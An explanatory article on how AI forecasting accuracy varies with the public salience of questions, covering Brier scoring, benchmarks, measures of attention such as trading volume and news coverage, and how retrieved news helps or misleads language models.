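# How AI forecasting accuracy varies with the public salience of questions

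## What AI forecasters do and how their accuracy is scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, records and general knowledge, whereas statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to past numbers. People have practised judgmental forecasting in tournaments and on betting markets for decades, and in the 2020s researchers began giving the same questions to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems' results on its ForecastBench test were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that professionals finished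 ahead of a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus that summer, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Forecasters are typically asked questions such as "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?", an example used in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Polls, betting prices and many articles bear on that question. Forecasters can also be asked whether Niger will have more riots in the next 30 days than in an average 30-day period over the past year. Conflict researchers count such events, but few of the world's news outlets follow Niger from week to week, and few people would think to bet on the answer.

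The election and riot questions differ in salience, the amount of public attention a question or its subject receives. A model trained on text may not be less accurate on the riots, even if people have written less about them. Next month's riot count will probably be similar to recent ones, whereas a close election can stay near a coin toss however many articles are written about it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes the wider problem as learning how AI forecasters' success on traditional questions declines on other kinds of questions.

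### From question to probability

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as giving a probability in answer to a question, using the information available on the forecast date, before the outcome can be observed. Each question has a resolution rule that defines what counts as a yes and by when. One example in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The rule required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power by the deadline. The answer was yes because Starship did so on 20 April, although it blew up minutes later.

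In the simplest set-up, the model receives only the text of the question and replies with a number. It bases that number on what it learned in training, which includes general knowledge and a rough sense of how often similar events happen, but no news later than the training text. Most serious systems therefore add retrieval, which means searching for documents and giving them to the model before it forecasts.

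In the system that Halawi and colleagues built, for example, a model breaks the question into sub-questions and turns these into search queries for news databases. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, drops the poor matches and summarises the rest. The forecasting model then reads the best summaries, reasons in writing and gives a probability. The system repeats this last step several times and takes a trimmed mean, an average that discounts the most extreme answers.

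Newer systems leave more of the searching to the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model research the same question independently, each choosing its next search based on what its last one found. The system uses several copies because single runs are unstable. A run might miss a key article or fixate on the wrong historical frequency. A plain average of the runs was hard to beat. A further model that read all the forecasts and settled on a number gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. The researchers improved on the average with a supervising model that looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches again to settle them, and only then gives its own probability.

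The last step is to adjust for hedging in the model's forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that a language model may answer 0.6 when the evidence warrants 0.85. They correct this with a formula that moves probabilities away from 0.5 by multiplying the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) by a number greater than 1. For example, doubling the log-odds turns 0.60 into 0.69 and 0.10 into about 0.01.

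### The Brier score

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bill pass? | 0.80 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
| Will the minister resign? | 0.30 | no (0) | 0.09 |
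| Will the ceasefire collapse? | 0.60 | no (0) | 0.36 |

The squared differences add up to 0.49, so the Brier score is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163. Most of the total comes from the ceasefire forecast, which favored the wrong outcome.

Counting right and wrong answers would discard much of the information in a probability forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both lean towards yes, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.20 and 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.30 and 0.90 if it does not. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and also rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is q, the expected score for a forecast f is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which is smallest when f equals q. When the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives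 an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30.

### Base rates and crowds

Whether a Brier score of 0.12 is good depends on the questions. A forecaster could ignore their content and give every question the same probability b, where b is the share of questions that end in yes. This base-rate forecast scores (1 − b)² on each yes question and b² on each no question, for an average of b(1 − b). That average is 0.25 if half the outcomes are yes and 0.09 if a tenth are. A model that scores 0.12 has therefore done much better than the base-rate forecast on the first set of questions, but worse on the second.

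Differences in base rates can distort comparisons between questions of high and low salience. Suppose half of a set of election questions end in yes, but only a tenth of a set of questions about outbreaks of violence do. A forecaster who gives every question its set's base rate will get a much better raw Brier score on the violence questions, which will therefore look far easier to forecast even though no skill was involved.

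Li and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market on which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They gave six models only the question text. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the base-rate forecast scored about 0.216. Four Claude models did slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, while a small Qwen model did worse, scoring 0.234. The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage because the researchers computed it from the outcomes, which no forecaster has in advance.

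A crowd forecast, meaning a market price or an aggregate of many people's probabilities on a given date, is a harder standard. On the 914 questions that Halawi and colleagues used for testing, the crowd scored 0.149, their retrieval system 0.179, and the best model without retrieval 0.208. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that its own forecasters beat a crowd forecast, the market price, on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, scoring 0.086 against 0.101. Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call; a Republican win would make them 0.108 and 0.130. That one race can change each score by more than a quarter, so small question sets deserve suspicion.

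To compare a model with the crowd question by question, Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use a crowd-anchored score:

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, P the model's, and Y the outcome. A positive s means the model did better. In the Iowa Senate race, Polymarket gave the Democrat 43% and Good Judgment's forecasters gave him 52%. He won, so a model that matched Good Judgment's 52% would have scored (0.43 − 1)² − (0.52 − 1)² = 0.325 − 0.230, or about +0.095, against Polymarket. If he had lost, the same forecast would have scored −0.086. Averaged over a set of questions, s is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's.

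The subtraction removes some of the difference in difficulty between questions, because a surprising outcome worsens the crowd's score too. But s depends on both the crowd and the model, so a high s may reflect poor forecasts by the crowd as much as good ones by the model. An s near zero is also ambiguous, because a model with no forecasting ability can score about zero by copying the crowd. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market price when the prompt included it, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

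### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines two separate kinds of error, poor calibration and poor discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

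Suppose a model gives ten events a probability of 0.9, and seven happen, and gives ten others a probability of 0.1, and three happen. The model has distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, but it is overconfident. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as if it had given all twenty events a probability of 0.5. If it had used 0.7 and 0.3 for the two groups instead, its score would have improved to 0.21.

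A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973, which Li and colleagues apply to their models, makes the bookkeeping exact:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score of the base-rate forecast, and depends only on the questions. A model therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. For Claude Opus on the later Polymarket questions, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The model mainly lacked discrimination, since perfect calibration would have lowered its score only to 0.181.

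Stretching the log-odds, as Alur and colleagues do, can improve calibration but doesn't change how events are ranked. Some studies also report the AUC, which measures only ranking: it is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports it with the Brier score for this reason. The distinction matters on obscure questions, where a model with little information could stay calibrated by giving cautious probabilities but lose discrimination. A user who checked only calibration would miss the problem.

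### Live tests, backtests and the training cutoff

In a live test, researchers record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so no AI system can have trained on the answers. ForecastBench, for example, issues a new set of questions every two weeks. In the original design by Karger and colleagues, teams entering AI systems had 24 hours to answer. Researchers must then wait for the outcomes, which takes between seven days and ten years for ForecastBench's questions from data series.

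In a backtest, a model forecasts events whose outcomes are already public, as if from a past date. Halawi and colleagues simulated up to five forecast dates for each question and searched only for articles from before each date. Backtests are quick and can be very large, which is why much of the evidence on salience comes from them. Alur and colleagues point out, however, that a fixed set of questions loses its value once newer models have trained on text from after the events, and that nobody can later collect expert forecasts that the original researchers did not gather.

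The training cutoff therefore matters a great deal. A model's training text should contain nothing written after that date. If an event happened before the cutoff, the training text may include its outcome. This is one form of leakage, which is information about an outcome that would not have been available at the forecast date. Published cutoffs are approximate. Karger and colleagues note that developers usually estimate them from the dates of the main training text, and that later training can add newer material.

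The dates reported for models can be wrong. The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a release in December 2025 and a training cutoff in January 2026, which cannot both be right. The study also starts the "post-cutoff" period on 30 June 2025 for every model. If the January cutoff is correct, at least 480 of the 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its training text ended.

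### Where the questions come from

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open publish questions and aggregate their members' probabilities. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold let people trade on the outcomes. On both, a question gets a crowd forecast because someone found it interesting enough to ask and others found it interesting enough to answer.

Researchers then filter the questions. Karger and colleagues take market questions with a lot of active trading, since these tend to be better written. Halawi and colleagues began with 48,754 questions, noted that many were ill-defined, overly personal or of niche interest, and removed those on Polymarket and Manifold that had drawn few forecasts or little trading. After this and other cuts, they kept 5,516 yes-or-no questions. Both teams had good reasons, but their filtering removes many of the questions that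 could be used to test how well a model forecasts when a question gets little attention.

News articles are another source of questions. Paid workers wrote the questions for ForecastQA, an early test, about events they had read about in the news, and language models can now write such questions. This method doesn't require traders, but it covers only events that news outlets chose to report.

Questions generated automatically from data series depend least on anyone's interest in the topic. ForecastBench fills fixed templates from sources such as FRED, a database of economic statistics, and ACLED, which records political violence and protest around the world. One question from September 2025, quoted by Bastani and colleagues, asked whether the Philippines would see more riots in a 30-day window than its average over the preceding 360 days. The same template works equally well for Niger. The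 prompt also gives the current value of the series, so a model can have usable numbers on a place that the press ignores. When Karger and colleagues described the question bank, it held 2,060 questions from platforms and markets and 4,375 from data series, 3,220 of them from ACLED.

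## What counts as a prominent or an obscure question

A question can be much less salient than its subject. Many people follow Nigerian politics, but few of them could name the candidates in a by-election for one state assembly, so a question about that by-election gets little attention. Attention also has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose something to count, such as dollars traded or articles published. A question can rank high on one measure and low on another, so a claim about salience is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure was used.

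Calling a question obscure often suggests three other properties that it may not have. The first is data sparsity, a shortage of records or text on which to base a forecast. The second is difficulty, meaning that a lot of uncertainty remains even after a forecaster has made good use of the available information. The third is novelty, meaning that the situation resembles few past cases. Any of these could make a forecast worse, and each can also occur in a widely followed question.

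### Four cases

| | Much data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Much attention** | A US national election | The first weeks of an unknown disease |
| **Little attention** | The temperature at a minor weather station | A local leadership dispute |

US elections attract a lot of news coverage and prediction-market trading, and forecasters can also draw on polls, past results and economic statistics. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, put trading on the two largest prediction markets at $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections and $2.7 billion for the 2026 midterms, with about $3.1 billion already traded on 2028. But not every US election is prominent. The presidential race accounted for 94% of the 2024 trading, while all that year's contests for governor together drew $4.4 million.

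A new disease can get heavy news coverage before much is known about it. In late January 2020, newspapers around the world were covering the new coronavirus, but nobody knew how deadly it was because nobody knew how many mild cases had gone uncounted. Thousands of articles repeated the same few facts, so a count of articles would have overstated how much data was available.

Few people care about the temperature at a minor weather station, but it may have decades of daily readings. Questions about that temperature can be easy or hard depending on the threshold, even when public attention and the available data are the same. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's high is 20°C and such forecasts miss by a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The probability that the high will exceed 20°C is then 50%, and the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. The probability that it will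 exceed 23°C is about 2%, and the expected score is about 0.02.

A local leadership dispute, such as one between two claimants to a town's chieftaincy, may be reported only on local radio. Nobody keeps a record of similar disputes, and no scheduled event will end this one. The question is also hard to write, because people may disagree about who is in charge. The answer might be common knowledge in the town but unavailable to anyone outside it. If a model did badly on such questions, we could not tell from the result alone whether the cause was low salience, sparse data or an unclear resolution rule.

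Questions in any of the four cases can be novel, and novelty can come with more attention. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines 802,863 resolved markets on Polymarket. Markets whose wording had no close precedent on the platform drew nearly four times as much trading as others on the same topic and from the same period. New wording is only a rough sign of a new situation, but the result is a reason to treat novelty and obscurity as separate properties.

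### Trading volume

Trading volume is the easiest measure to obtain, because prediction markets publish it for every question. Li and colleagues sorted their Polymarket questions into thirds by volume and used the thirds as a proxy for salience. An advantage of volume is that traders must care enough about a question to risk money on it. But they concentrate that money on very few questions. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, the top 1% of markets carried 62.4% of all trading, while the median market drew $3,542 and nearly a third drew less than $1,000. If all those markets were split into thirds, the top third would include markets with at most tens of thousands of dollars alongside the 2024 presidential market, which drew more than $3.6 billion.

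According to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), sport has made up 80% of volume on Kalshi, a US-regulated market, and 39% on Polymarket since July 2024. Politics made up 4% on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket. These shares depend partly on what a platform offers. Around the 2024 election, before Kalshi introduced sports trading, politics made up 90% of its volume. Ranking questions by volume can therefore do little more than separate sport from other topics, so a researcher studying attention should at least compare questions within a topic.

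A market's topic is a poor guide to its trading volume, though. Weather makes up a small share of all trading, but 88% of the 60,260 daily temperature markets in the data from Mahrous and Di Pietro reached $1,000 in volume, compared with 55% of markets on total scores in sports matches. A temperature question can therefore get little press coverage and still be traded fairly actively on Polymarket.

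Dollar figures from different years are not comparable either. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reported that combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket was $0.8 billion in July 2024 and $53 billion in July 2026. A market that drew $1 million in a month would have accounted for about one in every 800 dollars traded on the two platforms in July 2024 and one in every 53,000 in July 2026.

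How prominent a market appears also depends on how its trading is counted. Pew Research Center counts every contract at the $1 it would pay if correct, so 100 contracts bought at 2 cents each add $100 to volume although the buyer spent $2. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) instead reports what buyers paid on Polymarket, where sport and politics accounted for 65.3% of the money but only 25.4% of the purchases. A single threshold for prominence would not suit both Polymarket and Kalshi. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that, across the three topics it could compare, the median Polymarket market had roughly eight times as many trades as the median Kalshi market.

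Volume also rises with things that affect accuracy directly, which is a more serious problem for studies of accuracy. A market that stays open longer has more time to collect trades. Mahrous and Di Pietro compared contract features within topics and launch periods and found that planned duration had the strongest positive association with volume. An increase of one standard deviation in planned duration was associated with about 2.3 times the volume, though the relationship varied by topic and was close to zero for basketball. Forecasters also have to look further ahead on longer questions. People with something at stake in an outcome may trade to protect themselves, regardless of public interest in the question. Traders also have little to disagree about when a market is priced at 99%, but more reason to keep trading when the price swings between 40% and 60%.

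Researchers usually measure a question's prominence by its lifetime volume, the total traded by the time the market closes. A shock halfway through can raise that total and also make earlier forecasts less accurate. Heavily traded questions would then look harder to forecast even if attention had no effect. Predicting volume when the market opens would avoid this problem, but a model trained on earlier markets may predict poorly on later ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro built a model to predict from a contract's text whether its volume would reach $1,000. Its AUC was 0.940 within one period, but fell to 0.577 when they trained it on earlier markets and tested it on later ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

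### Number of forecasters

High trading volume can make a question look popular even when most of it comes from one rich enthusiast. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that among takers, the traders who accept offers posted by others, the top 1% of addresses accounted for 69.7% of volume.

One measure of a question's prominence is the number of people who forecast it on a platform such as Metaculus. This measure gives enthusiasts no more weight than anyone else. But it reflects the interests of the platform's members, who are not representative of the public, and it misses everyone who reads about an event without forecasting it. The count also grows while a question remains open, and a prize can attract forecasters to questions they would otherwise have ignored.

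### News articles per event

News coverage has the advantage that researchers can count it for events that nobody has put on a forecasting platform. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared coverage of armed conflict in 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026 with an attention ratio:

attention ratio = average monthly news articles / average monthly conflict events

The articles come from GDELT, a database that indexes news from thousands of outlets, mostly in English. Nemkova counted distinct web addresses because GDELT lists the same article several times if it mentions several actors or events. The conflict events come from ACLED, the source of many ForecastBench questions. Nemkova reports a 224-fold gap between Myanmar, which had the lowest ratio at 0.29 articles per event, and Israel, which had the highest at 63.9.

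Ukraine had the most articles of any country in the study, about 1.1 million, but also the most recorded events, 266,664. Its ratio of articles to events is therefore only 4.21, in the same middle group as Haiti and Mali. Poland has one of the four highest ratios despite having no war of its own, because the war in Ukraine and the refugees from it brought coverage while ACLED recorded almost no conflict events in Poland. A country with few recorded events can have a high ratio even if its coverage is modest.

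The ratio is useful for finding conflicts that the press neglects relative to the recorded violence. The total number of articles seems a better guide to how much a language model could have read about a country, and Ukraine has the highest total. Grouping countries by ratio instead of total coverage could lead to different conclusions about the same forecasts, so Nemkova's accuracy results, discussed later, depend on this choice.

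The ratio's inputs also have weaknesses. ACLED relies partly on news reports, so the denominator misses violence that no journalist hears about. This makes neglected countries look better covered than they are, which is why Nemkova regards the gap as an underestimate. The numerator includes little reporting in Burmese or Hausa. Nemkova also describes the article count as conflict-related coverage in the methods but as all types of news in the limitations, a difference that could matter a lot for Poland. Each country has a single ratio for all 74 months, so Israel's is the same before and after October 2023, although a forecaster would have faced very different amounts of news.

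### Wikipedia pageviews

Pageviews record what people look up, not what editors publish, and they come with dates. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, used them to measure attention to elections, coups and other political events in Africa and Latin America. The measure is the highest daily number of views of the country's English Wikipedia page from 14 days before the event to 14 days after it:

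S = max v(t), for t from T − 14 to T + 14

Here v(t) is the number of views on day t, and T is the day of the event. The window covers both the build-up to an election and the reaction to a coup. Adegbenro chose the country's page because many events have no page of their own, and whether someone writes one itself depends on how much attention the event gets.

This makes the measure less precise. An earthquake or a football match in the same month would raise the figure for an unrelated referendum, and large countries get more readers on any day. The measure also excludes readers of French, Spanish and Portuguese Wikipedia, who are numerous in these regions. Including the two weeks after the event is a problem for studies of forecasting, because a surprising result sends people to Wikipedia and the measure then partly reflects the outcome. Using only views from before the forecast date would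 avoid this.

### Frequency in training text

For a model that forecasts without searching, the most relevant measure of prominence may be how often its training text discussed the subject. Outsiders usually cannot count this. Nemkova had no access to the training data of either model in the study, so she used news volume as a substitute. Even a perfect count would miss a subject that became prominent after the training cutoff.

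Mentions are also hard to count accurately, as Adegbenro found when searching market titles for references to countries. A broad list of keywords matched the San Jose Sharks ice hockey team to Costa Rica and the football club Crystal Palace to Morocco. An early version of the search missed markets that named Nicolás Maduro but not Venezuela. Correcting this raised the trading recorded for Venezuela from $135.8 million to $213.1 million. The same ambiguities would affect a count of mentions in training text, on a far larger scale.

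### Which events get questions

Some kinds of question are far more common than others on forecasting platforms. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 357,359 Polymarket markets on sport and 243,242 on cryptocurrency, but 46,883 on politics and 20,330 on science. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample, 43% of all markets were on whether a cryptocurrency would go up or down in a 15-minute window. The platform can produce these markets from a template and settle them with a price feed.

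Adegbenro investigated what determines whether an event gets a prediction market. Between January 2022 and November 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament, with about $54.4 million in trading. They listed four contracts directly on the civil war in Sudan, with about $41,000 in trading, and three on Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, with about $4,600. The importance of the events does not easily explain these differences.

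Adegbenro proposes "settlement legibility" as the explanation, meaning how easily a platform can word and settle a question about an event. An event scores from 0 to 4, with up to two points for recurring in a standard form and up to two for producing clear evidence of the result. For example, a final score settles a football match, but traders can argue about whether a "military engagement" has taken place. In a coded sample of contracts, sport averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98, while security and conflict averaged 0.67.

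To test the explanation, Adegbenro needed events that had not become markets as well as those that had. The study took 131 from election calendars and conflict databases, before checking them against the platforms. Only 52 had at least one contract. Among the types of election, general elections did best, with 19 of 29, while only 6 of 34 legislative elections had one. So did 2 of 17 referendums and 2 of 12 coup attempts, but 4 of the 5 remaining events, which were outbreaks of armed conflict and irregular exits of leaders. The fitted model was:

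log-odds of a market = −6.99 + 0.433L + 0.485 ln S + 1.03A

L is the legibility score, S is the pageview measure, and A is 1 for Latin America and 0 for Africa. For an African election with L = 4 and a peak of about 12,200 views a day, the formula gives a 33% chance of a market. The same election in Latin America would have a 58% chance, and an African coup with L = 1 would have a 12% chance. Doubling the pageviews raises the odds by about 40%.

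These estimates are uncertain. Adegbenro decided in advance to accept the explanation only if the most legible events were at least 20 percentage points more likely to get a market than the least legible, and the coefficient on L was statistically significant. The gap was 10 points and the p-value was 0.056, so the explanation met neither condition. With 131 events, the test had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Referendums also fit the theory poorly, since they are easy to settle but platforms rarely list them. The evidence for attention is no stronger, with a p-value of 0.050. The study does establish that most of these national political events, including many elections, never became questions on either platform.

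If both attention and ease of settlement help an event get a market, the markets that exist will be a misleading sample. Little-known events will tend to appear only if they are easy to settle, and hard-to-settle events only if they are famous. Questions about US military action in Venezuela, for example, were hard to settle but attracted enormous interest. Among 269 contracts with recorded trading, Adegbenro found that a contract one point higher in legibility had less than half the trading value, after adjusting for region and topic. Comparing heavily traded questions with lightly traded ones may therefore also mean comparing vague questions with clear ones.

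For *ForecastGym*, a test of forecasting agents, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) dropped markets priced below 10% or above 90%, those closing within 48 hours, and those with vague rules or outcomes that were hard to verify. The remaining questions are still open and can be scored, but the filters exclude many cases that are unclear or hard to verify. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that markets overrepresent US-centric politics, economics and sport, and suggests generating questions from news articles to better control the mix. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) produced 2,621 questions this way. News-based questions can also be skewed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that its selection of events and its reliance on English-language news may bias its coverage.

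Every benchmark therefore leaves out the most obscure questions. If accuracy held steady from the most popular questions down to moderately obscure ones and then dropped sharply, a benchmark that stopped at moderately obscure questions would show no relationship between salience and accuracy. Questions drawn from data series can be more obscure than market questions, but only where someone already collects the data. The dispute over a town's chieftaincy has no market price to compare with a model's forecast and no database to supply the outcome, so a researcher who wanted to include it would have to write the question and then find out who won.

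## How media coverage shapes a language model's forecast

News about a subject can reach a language model through its training text or through articles that a search adds to the prompt. A chieftaincy dispute reported only on local radio may not reach the model by either route. More coverage clearly helps models on tests of factual memory, but its effect on forecasting is less straightforward because heavy coverage also spreads rumours, repeats stories and builds reputations. In some experiments, models did worse after seeing the news, or better when researchers hid the company's name in a headline.

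### Memory for obscure facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared how often a fact appeared in a model's training text with how well the model recalled it. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large model with public training data, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents contained the relevant pair of names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

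To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document they had counted for a sample of the questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model had been poor at those too. The documents themselves therefore seem to have caused much of the difference in accuracy. People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest facts, which also suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves.

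In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, measuring popularity by Wikipedia pageviews. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on questions about famous subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 15%, and the best version of GPT-3 they tested scored only 19%. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from a similar trend that the language model BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times its size, to match people on rare facts.

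Newer models have improved on rare facts without growing nearly that large. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on little-known facts for which sources give more than one account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every account for 5.48% of questions on average, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.38%.

The gap between famous and obscure subjects has narrowed but remains. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished between facts a model never stored and facts it stored but can't recall when asked. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, including two that asked about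 the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

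Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the obscure facts, but often needed to reason in writing before it could produce them. Reasoning helps a small model less, because the model may never have stored the fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the share of English-language facts known to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 only from 10.0% to 11.7%, and 75.2% remained unknown. Even large models do better on famous subjects. In *ShadowBench* (2026), a test in which models had to work out whom a question was about without seeing the name, the most advanced models did better on popular subjects in every category, while the pattern was less regular for models with 8 billion parameters.

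"Obscure" is also relative. The least-viewed pages in Calderon and colleagues' test are still Wikipedia pages, and many local disputes don't have one.

Retrieval can make up for much of what a model has not memorised. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models became most accurate on the rarest facts, as people were. An ordinary search engine also helped most on rare facts, although it was slightly worse at finding the right passage for them. But retrieval can also introduce errors. Mallen and colleagues found that adding one retrieved passage corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The passage contained the right answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 newly got right and 14% of those it newly got wrong. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did at least as well without the passage.

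### Recalling facts and forecasting events

A model that remembers facts well may still forecast poorly. Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time, but forecasts often depend on such facts, such as a candidate's current standing in the polls. The answer to a forecasting question should not be in the training text, except in a backtest where the model can draw on a memorised outcome.

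How much a forgotten fact matters depends on how far it would have moved the forecast. If q is the probability that a forecaster would reach with all the available information, and f is the probability actually given, the expected Brier score can be rewritten as:

expected score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term is uncertainty that nobody could remove, and the second is the error added by missing information. Suppose that a party has held a seat for 40 years, so a well-informed forecaster would give it a 90% chance in a by-election. If a model lacks this fact and forecasts 60%, the second term is 0.09. If it lacks only the candidate's previous job, which would have moved its forecast from 88% to 90%, the second term is 0.0004. Two models could therefore score very differently on a trivia test about a region and still forecast its elections about equally well.

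The prompt can also provide information the model doesn't recall. For example, ForecastBench's questions about data series include the current figure. Poor recall should reduce accuracy most when the model has no search tool, the prompt contains no data, and the answer depends on local details.

### Adding news to the prompt

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested directly whether news improves forecasts. They started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025. They removed low-volume markets, many of which were personal or specific to the site, and further filtering left 392 questions. From these they drew 150, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every question twice, first given only the question and its creation date, then also given up to ten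 news snippets from before that date.

The table gives the share of questions on which the models' yes or no was right, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Average accuracy across all six categories barely changed, from 64% to 62%. GPT-5 improved from 63% to 66% and did not get worse in any category, while the other three models each lost between two and four points. The harm may therefore depend partly on how well a model handles news. The category results are also uncertain, because a single question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points. The largest drop, in entertainment, amounts to three or four questions per model.

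Karkar and Chopra's Brier scores warrant more caution than their accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the worst possible score would have been 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Most likely, the model sometimes reported its confidence in a "no", and the scoring treated that number as the probability of "yes".

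Karkar and Chopra describe three ways news led models to make wrong forecasts. One is recency bias, which means giving too much weight to the latest reports. Without news, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, because the index was struggling to pass 6,000 and few trading days were left. After reading about record highs and analysts' targets of 6,100, it predicted the opposite. Another is giving too much weight to rumours. A model correctly forecast that US tariffs on China were unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that such an increase was likely.

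The remaining failure, definition drift, happens when search results change how the model interprets the question. One question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly recognised MATS as an academic programme that usually opened applications then. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model answered no based on the show's registration dates.

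These failures should affect different questions. Events that many journalists follow attract rumours and excited headlines. Definition drift is more likely when a little-known subject shares its name with a better-known one, so it should mostly hurt obscure questions. Lu (2025) reports in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that one search tool sometimes returned articles that were several years old, which often confused the models even when the prompt included the articles' dates. This problem may be worse for neglected subjects, because old articles may be all that a search can find when nobody has written about a subject recently.

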